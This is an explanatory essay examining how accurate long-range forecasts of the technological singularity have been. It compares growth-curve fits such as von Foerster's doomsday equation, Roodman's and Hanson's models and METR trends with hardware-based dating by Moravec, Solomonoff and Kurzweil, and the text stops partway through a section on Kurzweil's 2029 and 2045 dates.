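# How accurate are long-range forecasts of the technological singularity, and what sets the pace of progress?

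## What a singularity forecast claims

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technological progress becomes so fast that nobody can foresee its results. Most people who expect one think machines more intelligent than humans will cause it, and many have predicted a date. The best-known prediction is 2045, made by the American inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil.

The word "singularity" goes back to a remark by John von Neumann, one of the mathematicians behind the modern computer. In the 1958 obituary *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human life could not continue in its familiar form. As Ulam paraphrased him, von Neumann offered no mechanism beyond the acceleration itself.

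In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought people would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both to build the first such machine.

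Even if a machine can design a better machine, the improvement may be small and the next one harder to find, in which case the process dies out. The argument therefore needs another premise, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects an explosion, supplied in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Each improvement has to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. The technology writer Kevin Kelly doubts the earlier assumption that humans can create an intelligence greater than their own. He pointed out in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* that a chimpanzee is far more intelligent than an ant but still cannot make a mind smarter than its own.

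Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, turned the singularity into a named event. In a January 1983 piece for *Omni* magazine, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He also complained that a novelist could no longer set an intelligible story more than a century ahead without putting a nuclear war in between. Ten years later, Vinge (1993) argued his case at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium. He thought von Neumann had been talking about ordinary progress, whereas he considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. Without it, he expected only "a glut of technical riches,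 never properly absorbed".

### Acceleration, explosion, horizon

So the word already had more than one meaning by 1993, and Yudkowsky's essay sorts them into three.

Accelerating change, whose main advocate is Kurzweil, is the view that new technology speeds up the development of further technology, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change in the future. Its strong form holds that technology follows curves smooth enough to predict when a given machine will arrive. An intelligence explosion is Good's feedback loop, in which smarter minds build still smarter ones. The event horizon, Vinge's sense, is the claim that nobody can predict a world run by superhuman minds, just as you could not know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move unless you played as well as it does.

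Yudkowsky observed that the modest versions of these claims support each other, while the strong versions contradict each other. For example, someone who extends Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing capacity doubles about every 18 months, to the year 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assumes that the period after that arrival is predictable and that superhuman designers would not change the pace of chip progress.

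*The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) combines three meanings of the singularity. The first is acceleration: the book defines the singularity as a future period when technological change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. The same chapter also describes machines improving their own designs in ever faster cycles, which is Good's intelligence explosion, and a horizon that Kurzweil found difficult, "although not impossible", to look beyond. Refuting one of these claims does not refute the other two, and a supporter can always point to whichever has the strongest evidence.

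Accelerating progress, an intelligence explosion and a horizon beyond which prediction fails could each occur without the others. In Vinge's glut of riches, computers and medicine improve at an increasing rate, but no machine ever outthinks its makers. A single machine cleverer than any human might need thirty years to design a slightly better successor. Nobody could predict in detail what it would do next, so there would be a horizon of sorts, yet technology as a whole need not speed up. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) describes a third combination, held by the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts both acceleration and superintelligence but sees no break in history, because on a cosmic scale the step is no more important than earlier rises in complexity.

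In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter imagined a society of software minds running on ever faster computers. If everything inside speeds up uniformly, the inhabitants may notice nothing unusual. People outside soon can't follow the activity, which may eventually look to them like random noise. Neither group sees intelligence explode, and Hutter asked whether it has exploded at all. This is a practical problem for forecasters, because someone has to be able to judge whether the forecast came true.

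### Three curves, and where a date comes from

Behind most singularity forecasts lies a rising curve, and which kind of curve it is matters more than how steep it looks. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the standard equations. Let A stand for the level of technology, and let its speed of growth depend on A raised to some power r:

dA/dt = kAʳ

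With r equal to 1 the growth is exponential, and each doubling takes the same time. With r above 1 it is hyperbolic: each doubling takes less time than the last, and A reaches infinity at a finite date. The logistic curve starts from the exponential and subtracts a term that is tiny at first:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

As A approaches K, the second term cancels the first and growth stops. But the ceiling can rise. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* starts from a logistic equation of this kind for a population. If the ceiling rises fast enough as the population grows, the population grows to infinity instead of following an S-curve.

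In the table below, all three curves start at 1 and double in the first ten years. The exponential curve keeps doubling every ten years. On the hyperbolic curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before (10 years, then 9, then 8.1), and the infinite series of intervals adds up to exactly 100 years. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 200.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
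|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| 30 | 8.0 | 10.4 | 7.8 |
| 40 | 16 | 29 | 15 |
| 60 | 64 | 415 | 50 |
| 80 | 256 | 39,700 | 115 |
| 100 | 1,024 | infinite | 169 |

At year 20 the three columns are within 9% of each other, and few measures of technological progress are precise enough to tell them apart. If human-level AI (AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people) requires a level of 1,000, it arrives just before year 100 on the exponential curve, in year 65 on the hyperbola, and never on the logistic curve. An analyst in year 20 could defend any of these forecasts with the same data.

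Real data can also fit more than one curve. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a human expert would take. It found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is exponential growth. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's results for 15 leading models instead. In their fit, growth was fastest on 6 June 2025 and had already begun to slow. They did not claim to have shown a slowdown, and wrote that data alone cannot rule out either curve. Their fit can be tested, because a logistic curve is halfway to its ceiling when it is growing fastest. A later model that went well past double the mid-2025 level would contradict this fit, but would leave open a logistic curve with a higher ceiling.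 Current exponential trends are also fully consistent with the model in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement (2020)*, which reaches infinity in finite time.

Kurzweil and his doubters agree on much. Kurzweil accepts that every single technology follows an S-curve and levels off, but he claims that a new technology takes over each time, so the S-curves add up to an exponential. Ge and colleagues build their model in much the same way, multiplying one S-curve for basic language models by another for models trained to reason step by step. They conclude that the exponential ends when breakthroughs stop coming. Kurzweil and his doubters disagree about whether the next S-curve will arrive on time, which can't be settled by fitting curves to the previous ones.

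Even if growth is exponential, the curve alone doesn't give a date for the singularity. One of Kelly's objections to Kurzweil was that an exponential has the same shape everywhere, so the near-vertical part always seems to lie just ahead of whoever draws the graph. Someone who drew the same chart in 1800, he argued, would have concluded that the singularity was happening then. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, conceded that mathematically the singularity is neither a point of infinity nor a "discrete event", but replied that a smooth curve can still have abrupt consequences. Only a few thousand scientists cared when the early internet grew from 10,000 machines to 80,000, but the growth from 10 million to 80 million, which looked identical on a graph, changed the world.

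Kurzweil's answer is fair, but it makes the date depend on a threshold, such as the computing power of a human brain. The forecast date is when the curve crosses that threshold. If the threshold is wrong by a factor of a thousand, the date moves by about ten doublings, which is about a decade at the rate Kurzweil gives for information technology, one doubling a year.

A hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at a specific date, but writers draw quite different forecasts from that date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite, and he treats the date as a sign that something the model leaves out must take over before then. The model may still describe an enormous rise up to that point. According to *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution (2024)*, other writers have read such a date as proof that the growth cannot last, or as the mark of a coming technological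 transition.

The computer scientist Ed Felten, a singularity sceptic, wrote in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially over time. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, disputed this in a comment on the post, writing that population growth had sped up from 0.001% a year to 1% over the long run. He agreed that growth rates cannot rise for ever, but thought the better question was whether they could still reach 10% or 100% a year. He thought most people would count that as a singularity, whether or not growth ever became infinite. Ord adds that some growth outruns every exponential but never reaches infinity. One example is Kurzweil's "double exponential", in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

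### Event, date and cause

The forecast "The singularity will come by 2045 because computers keep getting cheaper" contains three claims: that the event will happen, that it will happen by a certain date, and that a named cause will produce it. Some of these claims can be right while others are wrong.

Vinge was surer that the singularity would happen than of how or when. In 1983 he wrote that the process leading to it could not yet be predicted and was "not important" (Fisher and Severini, 2025, *Making AI Inevitable*). By 1993 he had four routes to superhuman intelligence: AI, computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He took the number of routes as a further reason for confidence. This reason is weaker than it sounds, because by his own account the first three routes depend largely on better hardware, and a stall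 in hardware would set back all three. His date range, 2005 to 2030, relies on the same hardware trend. To his credit, he also described how the forecast could fail. Hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work, and the world would have very powerful machines that never woke up.

Good put the odds of an ultraintelligent machine being built in the twentieth century at better than even. None was, which counts against his timing but doesn't bear on his argument about machine designers. A forecast can also get the date right for the wrong reason. Suppose someone predicts the year human-level AI will arrive by assuming that chips will become a hundred times cheaper, and it arrives that year because companies spent a hundred times more on computers instead. The date would be right by luck, and the forecaster's next date would deserve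 no extra trust. Kurzweil's account of the cause is loose enough to fit almost any outcome. He expected scientists to work out how the brain operates and copy its methods, but in 2006 he described this as a kind of existence proof that the software would come, and allowed that there were other sources of intelligent algorithms.

The forecasts draw on four possible causes of AI progress. The first is hardware and spending, since cheaper chips and larger budgets let developers run bigger computations. The second is better software, which gets more out of the same chips. The third is organised human effort, meaning the growing number of researchers who improve hardware and software, and the firms, universities and governments that pay them. The fourth is AI itself, which may take over part of that research and so speed up its own development. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion*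 distinguishes three loops through which this could happen: AI could improve AI software, improve chip technology or expand chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays because developers only have to train a new model, while expanding chip production means building new factories.

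## Dates read off long-run growth curves

The oldest way to date a singularity is to fit a curve to centuries of data and find the year in which it becomes vertical. The American historian Henry Adams tried something like this in *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), using coal to measure progress. He estimated that the power people got from coal had doubled about every ten years from 1840 to 1900, and he checked the figure against steamships. In 1905 a traveller could cross the ocean on 30,000 horsepower. Halving that every ten years gave Adams 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought accurate enough. He expected that if progress kept up its pace, Americans alive in 2000 would control "unlimited power".

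Doubling every ten years multiplies power by about a thousand in a century, but it never makes the curve vertical, so Adams could not get an end date from coal. He derived his dates from a different rule in a 1909 essay, reprinted in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. He divided the history of human thought into phases and supposed that the length of each phase in years is the square root of the length of the one before it. The mechanical phase had lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, so an electric phase would last about 17 and a half years, until 1917, and an "ethereal" phase about four more, bringing thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. Fisher and Severini give the outer limit of his forecast as 2025, which comes from a variant in which the mechanical phase lasts until 2000.

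No data could make this rule valid, because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. If the phases are measured in months instead of years, the mechanical phase lasts 3,600 months, the electric phase 60 and the ethereal phase fewer than eight. Thought then reaches its limit in 1905, four years before Adams wrote the essay. He did say he was guessing "merely for the amusement of guessing".

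### The doomsday equation

In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published a much better curve in the journal *Science*, under the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". In the usual models of animal populations, crowding slows growth. The three argued that humans are different because they communicate. A larger human population can form larger coalitions against nature, so its growth rate may rise as it gets bigger:

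dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

Here N is the population, and a₀ and k are constants to be found from data. They collected 24 estimates of world population covering about two thousand years, and the best fit was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The typical error was about 7%, which is impressive for two numbers and an exponent. As t approaches 2026.87 the denominator shrinks to zero and the population becomes infinite.

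The exact day was a joke. The population biologist Joel Cohen says in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The fitted date did fall in mid-November, but Cohen says it had an error of plus or minus five and a half years.

The table sets the formula beside rounded United Nations estimates of what happened.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Formula's growth per year |
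|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14% |

For three decades the formula's predictions were, if anything, too low. The mathematician Brad Willms noted in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway to doomsday, the population was still higher than the formula predicted. The prediction overtook the actual population at about that point, and by 2020 it was more than three times too high.

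But the trend had broken much earlier. The formula needs the growth rate to keep rising, and *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) points out that growth peaked in the 1960s, just after the formula was published. The actual growth rate fell below the formula's in about 1975. The total population stayed above the curve for about another twenty years, because it had started ahead and was still growing fast. As late as 1987, Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. He was right about the total, but the growth rate already showed that the forecast was going wrong.

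On a hyperbola with an exponent this close to 1, the time left until the curve reaches infinity is one divided by the growth rate. The formula's growth rate in 1960 was 1.5% a year, and one divided by 0.015 is 67 years. World population now grows by a little under 1% a year, which puts infinity more than a century away, so the date has moved back since 1960 by more years than have passed.

Von Foerster's team justified their trust in the curve by calculating that Charlemagne, with the evidence available to him, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These converging estimates show that the same curve had described many centuries of growth, but not that the cause of that growth would continue. It didn't continue, and Cohen's explanation is that people chose to have fewer children.

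Luis Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, thinks critics have taken a tongue-in-cheek paper too literally, since von Foerster and his co-authors expected some limit to take effect before doomsday. The original paper supports him. It proposes a "peoplo-stat", a social control on population, and calculates that keeping the population steady would require cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. According to Shendruk, the global birth rate has since fallen by roughly half. So von Foerster and his co-authors identified the change that would defeat their formula, and its size, but treated it as a policy that would be extraordinarily difficult to carry out.

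### From people to output

The economist Michael Kremer gave a more precise mechanism than a coalition against nature in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Everyone can use an idea at once, unlike a field. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people will make twice as many inventions, and technology will improve at a rate proportional to the population. Kremer also assumed that for most of history people turned any extra food into more children, so population grew as fast as technology allowed. Together, these assumptions make the population's growth rate proportional to its size, which is von Foerster's curve with k equal to 1. Kremer's population series began in one million BC, and the relation roughly held until the demographic changes of the twentieth century.

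He also had a test that did not depend on the shape of a curve. When the ice sheets melted, rising seas cut human populations off from each other for some ten thousand years. If more people means more ideas, technology should have advanced faster in the larger regions. By 1500 the Old World had the densest population and the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas and then Australia. The inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, had died out. These are only a handful of cases, and the regions also differed in crops and animals, but the comparison is better evidence for the mechanism than another well-fitting curve would be.

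Kremer gave no date for a singularity. In his model, people who become rich enough have fewer children, so growth slows long before it becomes infinite. In *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019), the essayist Scott Alexander explained what this means for forecasts. More technology used to produce more people, who produced more technology, but in the 1960s more technology stopped producing more people. Industrial machinery made up for some of the lost population growth, but it did not turn wealth into researchers. AI might restore this feedback loop if money can buy machines that do research, though research productivity, the improvement obtained per researcher, has been falling in many fields and would work against it.

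Robin Hanson, another economist, doubted that one smooth curve described long-run growth. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted estimates of world output over two million years with a series of steady growth rates, each replacing the last. Output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry, so the growth rate jumped by a factor of about 250 and then about 140. A third jump of similar size would make output double every nine to sixteen days. Hanson based his timing on how much the economy grew in each mode before the next one started, a factor of a few hundred. This weakly suggested to him that a new mode might appear within a century, and the evidence is weak because the pattern includes only two jumps.

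The most careful version of the single curve is David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Roodman put randomness inside the growth equation, so that a shock such as a plague or a century of unusually good growth affects later output. Earlier fits had treated each departure from the curve as a measurement error. His model therefore produces a range of possible futures instead of one line. Fitted to data on world output from 10,000 BC to 2019, it gives a median date of 2047 for the explosion.

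Growth in recent decades had been slower than his model implied, and he did not offer 2047 as a timetable. He concluded only that the world economy looks unstable over the very long run, which could mean collapse as well as explosion. The check that exposed the population formula is a similar reason for caution here. World output grew by about 5% a year in the 1960s but has grown by roughly 3% a year since the 1980s, whereas on an accelerating curve the growth rate should have risen.

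All these fits depend on estimates of numbers that nobody recorded. Estimates of the world's population in the year 1 differ by a factor of nearly two, and figures for earlier dates are largely guesswork. The researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the early data are too poor to show whether growth sped up smoothly or jumped with the industrial revolution. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko refitted the population record from 10,000 BC to 2023 and found roughly exponential growth at first, then a gradual speeding up, and a true hyperbola only from about 1700. That hyperbola points to 2030, close to the date forecast in 1960, but it rests on about three centuries of evidence rather than twenty. The date also depends on the exponent chosen. In the interactive model on the web page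 *End of the world in 2026?*, a singularity near 2100 also fits reasonably well if the exponent rises from 0.99 to 1.17.

Extending a curve backward far beyond its data can also produce odd results. Von Foerster's formula puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe, and his team treated this as a bit of fun. Sharov and Gordon (2013), in *Life Before Earth*, took a similar result seriously. They estimated that the useful DNA in the most complex organisms has doubled about every 376 million years, and followed the line back to a single pair of DNA letters 9.7 billion years ago. The Earth is only 4.5 billion years old, so they concluded that life began elsewhere. They considered and rejected the more ordinary explanation that early evolution did not follow the line.

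### Counting milestones

Some writers plot the turning points of history instead of population or output. Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* has a chart of events from the formation of the galaxy to the computer, with the time before the present on one axis and the gap to the next event on the other. On logarithmic scales the points lie close to a straight line, because the gaps shrink in proportion to the time before the present. Kurzweil took this as support for what he calls the law of accelerating returns. According to Fisher and Severini, he traces this law back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang. His date of 2045 comes from his computing curves, not from this chart.

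The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled his own list, running from the origin of life to the information revolution. In *The 21st Century Singularity and Its Big History Implications* (2018), Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run historical patterns, fitted hyperbolas to both lists. The curve for Kurzweil's list put the singularity in about 2029, and the curve for Panov's put it in about 2027. Korotayev noted that both dates were close to von Foerster's and thought he had found a real regularity in the growth of complexity. He expected the pace of change to slow after that date, rather than technology to explode.

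The three dates may not independently confirm one another, because the milestone charts could simply reflect that people remember recent events in more detail. Suppose a historian lists the same number of events for the last hundred years, for the nine hundred before that and for the nine thousand before that. Whatever actually happened, the gaps between events will shrink in proportion to the time remaining, and the line will point to roughly the date of the list. A monk in 1300 who listed the Creation, the Flood, the founding of Rome and the last few popes would have calculated a singularity date of about 1300 in the same way.

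When accused of picking his events, Kurzweil replied that he had combined fifteen lists from different sources, including encyclopaedias and museums. This clears him of choosing points to fit the line, but all fifteen compilers lived at the end of the twentieth century, so their lists may still favour recent events, which are easier to remember. That bias alone wouldn't put Korotayev's dates a quarter of a century after the lists were made, but the gap is very small on a line that covers billions of years.

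Kurzweil's chart drew on a list of 28 milestones by the physicist Theodore Modis, who objected to the exponential curve and fitted the milestones with a logistic one. He reasoned that anything growing in a limited space eventually fills it, so the rate of change should rise, peak and fall, and he placed the peak at about the present. In *Links Between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2022), he wrote that five new milestones should have appeared by then if the exponential curve were right, and that he had seen none. His logistic curve puts the next two in about 2033 and 2078.

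This is a proper attempt at a test, but unfortunately Modis also judged the result. There is no rule for deciding what counts as a milestone on the scale of the origin of life or the invention of writing. Someone who believed in the exponential trend could propose gene editing and large language models, and Modis could reject them.

### A logistic forecast for AI

Counts of AI systems and papers avoid some of that trouble, because other people have already done the counting. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, used them to fit the history of AI as a stack of logistic curves, one for each wave of enthusiasm:

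L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + exp(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

Each wave i eventually adds aᵢ systems, grows fastest in year mᵢ and is more spread out when wᵢ is larger. The main data were the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023. The best fit had three waves, centred on 1957, 1993 and the middle of 2024, with ceilings of about 15, 63 and 1,665 systems. A separate curve for AI papers from 2008 to 2023 had its midpoint in late 2024.

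Jin and colleagues forecast that this wave will fade between about 2035 and 2040 because they define the end of a wave as two standard deviations after its midpoint, when a logistic curve has reached 97% of its ceiling. That gives 2040 for systems and 2036 for papers. They conclude that the singularity will not come soon unless a basic breakthrough starts a fourth wave.

The data stop in 2023 and both midpoints fall in 2024, so the team had not yet seen growth slow down. They inferred the whole second half of the wave from the shape of the first. They took the poor fit of a plain exponential as strong evidence against endless exponential growth. They also tried a formula from the study of financial bubbles, in which growth accelerates towards a critical date. It scored almost the same as theirs on a standard measure that penalises extra parameters (168.9 against 168.6, where lower is better),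 although its percentage errors were larger. Much the same record can therefore be read as a wave about to level off or as a run-up to a critical date.

As of the end of 2026, AI's abilities have grown faster since 2024 than they did in 2024, so their growth did not peak that year. Even the logistic curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to the length of tasks AI models can complete is steepest in June 2025. But a count of AI systems doesn't measure their abilities, since a model that can do a researcher's job and a slightly better image classifier each add one to the total.

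The model's forecast of counts has barely been tested. According to its fitted values, developers add about 96 well-known systems a year at the peak and about 89 a year in December 2026, a drop of 8% that nobody could distinguish from ordinary variation. The predicted decline becomes hard to miss only when the yearly counts fall to half their peaks, in 2030 for papers and 2032 for systems. If the counts keep rising instead, a defender of the model can still say that a fourth wave has begun.

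## Dates read off computer hardware: Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil

Another way to get a date is to leave history aside and ask when computers will be as powerful as a human brain. The forecaster estimates how many operations per second the brain performs, then extends the trend in price-performance (the computation per second that a fixed sum of money buys) until that sum buys a brain's worth. Hardware alone does nothing, so the last step is to add some years for the software:

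date = start year + doubling time × log₂(brain estimate / current capacity) + software lag

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to come.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists know roughly what it computes. It detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching a retina takes a billion instructions a second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it takes 100 trillion instructions a second.

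Moravec also wrote that $1,000 bought a million instructions a second in 1990. Reaching 100 trillion requires 26.6 doublings, and at 18 months each, that takes until 2030. But he thought the doubling time had shrunk from two years in the period after the war to 18 months in the 1980s and about 12 months in the late 1990s. The same calculation gives 2043 with a doubling time of two years and 2017 with one of 12 months. Moravec expected home computers to match the brain's power before 2030.

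The formula takes the logarithm of the brain estimate, which reduces the effect of an error in that estimate on the date. The table shows how many years the date moves.

| Doubling time | Brain estimate wrong by 10× | by 100× | by 10,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 | 6.6 | 13 |
| 18 months | 5.0 | 10 | 20 |
| 2.5 years | 8.3 | 17 | 33 |
| 4 years | 13 | 27 | 53 |

The forecast date is more sensitive to errors in the doubling time, because they recur in every doubling still to come. If computing power had doubled only every two and a half years from 1990, Moravec's home computer with the power of a human brain would arrive in 2056.

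### How Moravec's date moved

Moravec had been making this calculation since the 1970s, and *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) lists his earlier answers. In 1974 he put the brain at a trillion operations a second and thought an Apollo-scale effort could wire together a million chips to match it in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. By the end of the decade nobody was going to pay for that, so he allowed 20 years for a supercomputer to match the brain. His 1988 book *Mind Children* raised the brain estimate to 10 trillion. He raised it again, to 100 trillion, when he scaled up the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina.

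His date therefore slipped from about 1984 to about 2030, mostly because he went from a machine that costs three billion dollars to one that costs $1,000. That drop in price takes between 21 and 22 doublings, or 32 years at 18 months each. The hundredfold rise in the brain estimate adds only another ten years.

The most important number in the calculation is therefore how much somebody will pay for the computer. Moravec chose $1,000 because he saw no reason to use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". AI companies have since spent far more than $20 million on training a single model, because they can sell copies of its work to millions of customers. Moravec did expect factories to train robots on huge computers and copy the results into cheap ones, but he still dated human-level machines by the price of the cheap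 computer.

The wording of Moravec's 1988 forecast came into dispute after Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, staged an imaginary argument in which Moravec predicted human-level AI for about 2010. Paul Christiano replied in the comments by quoting the book, which projected that, if the trend continued, 10 trillion operations a second would be available for $10 million before 2010 and for $1,000 by 2030. Christiano read this as a forecast of hardware, with the large effects of AI coming somewhere between 2010 and 2030. The essayist gwern likewise thought Moravec treated hardware as a precondition for research to properly begin.

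On that reading, Moravec did well. By his account, Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers in 2004 for about six million dollars and measured more than 10 trillion operations a second. But no human-level AI followed within a few years, so even a correct hardware date is little help in predicting when AI will reach human level.

### From a brain's worth of hardware to a singularity

Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 draws heavily on Moravec. Vinge cited him on how steadily hardware had improved, and reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop on thinking machines accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Counted from 1992, that is 2002 to 2032, almost the same as Vinge's range, so the two forecasts should not count as independent.

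One minority at the workshop thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that a single neuron computes far more than most people assumed, which might leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. At 18 months per doubling, that would take fifty years to make up, and Vinge thought progress in chips might stop before then. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also worked from estimates of the brain's processing power in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998), where he argued for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of this century.

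None of this explains why matching the brain should lead to a singularity. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the theory of machine learning, had supplied a mechanism. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined that people would buy artificial computer scientists and set them to work on making computers cheaper:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the research community, people and machines together, and starts at 1. x is the computing power a dollar buys, R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers, and A is a constant chosen so that the human community alone doubles x every four years. More researchers make computers cheaper, so the same spending buys more artificial researchers. For any positive R, c reaches infinity at a finite date, so growth is hyperbolic, as in an intelligence explosion.

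To get a date from his equations, Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to one brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match all the world's computer scientists, would have cost $100 billion. With the price halving every four years, they would cost $100 million in 2025. If somebody then spent $10 million a year on them, the equations would reach infinity about 11 years later, in 2036. He expected the research community to grow at least a hundredfold by then, not infinitely. The 2036 date leaves out the uncertainty about when researchers would find a general theory of problem solving, which he thought had to come first and could take anywhere from one to 50 years.

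A cruder version of the loop appears in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* (1996), a message from Yudkowsky to a futurist mailing list. If researchers need two years of work to double computing power, and the researchers are themselves computers, then the first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, for a total of four years. His essay "Staring into the Singularity", as quoted in Papworth (2005), *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, combined this with an estimate of the brain's computing power to get 2021.

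Hanson had already objected on the mailing list that each step might be harder than the last. Yudkowsky answered that minds running ever faster could more than make up for any added difficulty. Two years later, in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* (1998), Yudkowsky called the passage an illustration of feedback rather than a plausible scenario, because nothing guaranteed that the doublings would continue. The year 2021 passed without a singularity, but he had withdrawn the reasoning long before then.

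### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil based his dates on the same brain-equivalence calculation, but he explained the hardware trend with a general theory. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that biological and technological evolution both use the products of each stage to make the next, so their speed and power grow exponentially. He also argued that people put more resources into a process as it becomes more cost-effective, so the growth rate itself grows.

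For computing he turned this into a small model. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. This gives ordinary exponential growth. He then added spending on computers, N, which grows exponentially too:

dW/dt ∝ N × V

Now W's growth rate is proportional to N, so the growth rate rises exponentially and the result is a double exponential. Kurzweil made a slip here. The formula he printed for the solution simplifies to an exponential of time squared, in which the growth rate rises only in a straight line. The curve he fitted to 49 machines of the twentieth century, however, is a true double exponential:

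computations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

On this curve, the doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to 14 months in 2000 and eight months in 2045. The essay's estimate for the brain is 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. The curve reaches that level in about 2023. If the doubling time had stayed at its 2000 level, the date would have been about 2028, so the extra acceleration makes the date four or five years earlier.

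Kurzweil also assumed that a neural network's simple calculations were at least a hundred times cheaper than a conventional processor's, and he counted those calculations from 2000 onwards. He estimated that this brought his dates forward by about six years.

The weakest part of the theory is the claim that a new technology always takes over when an old one levels off. Kurzweil counted five technologies so far: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected integrated circuits to reach their limit by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to follow. He thought competition would always produce a successor, and wrote in *The Singularity Is Near* that "we would have to repeal capitalism" to stop the progression. Competition explains why companies keep looking for a successor, but it can't guarantee that a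 physically workable one exists. Four transitions are also little evidence for a law.

### Why 2029, and why 2045

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil compared several ways of estimating the brain's capacity. One began with a University of Texas simulation of part of the cerebellum, which needed about 10,000 calculations a second for each neuron. For 100 billion neurons, that comes to 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Other estimates were near 10¹⁴, and he used 10¹⁶ to be safe. He thought copying a particular person's mind would require a more detailed simulation, with perhaps 10¹⁹ calculations a second.

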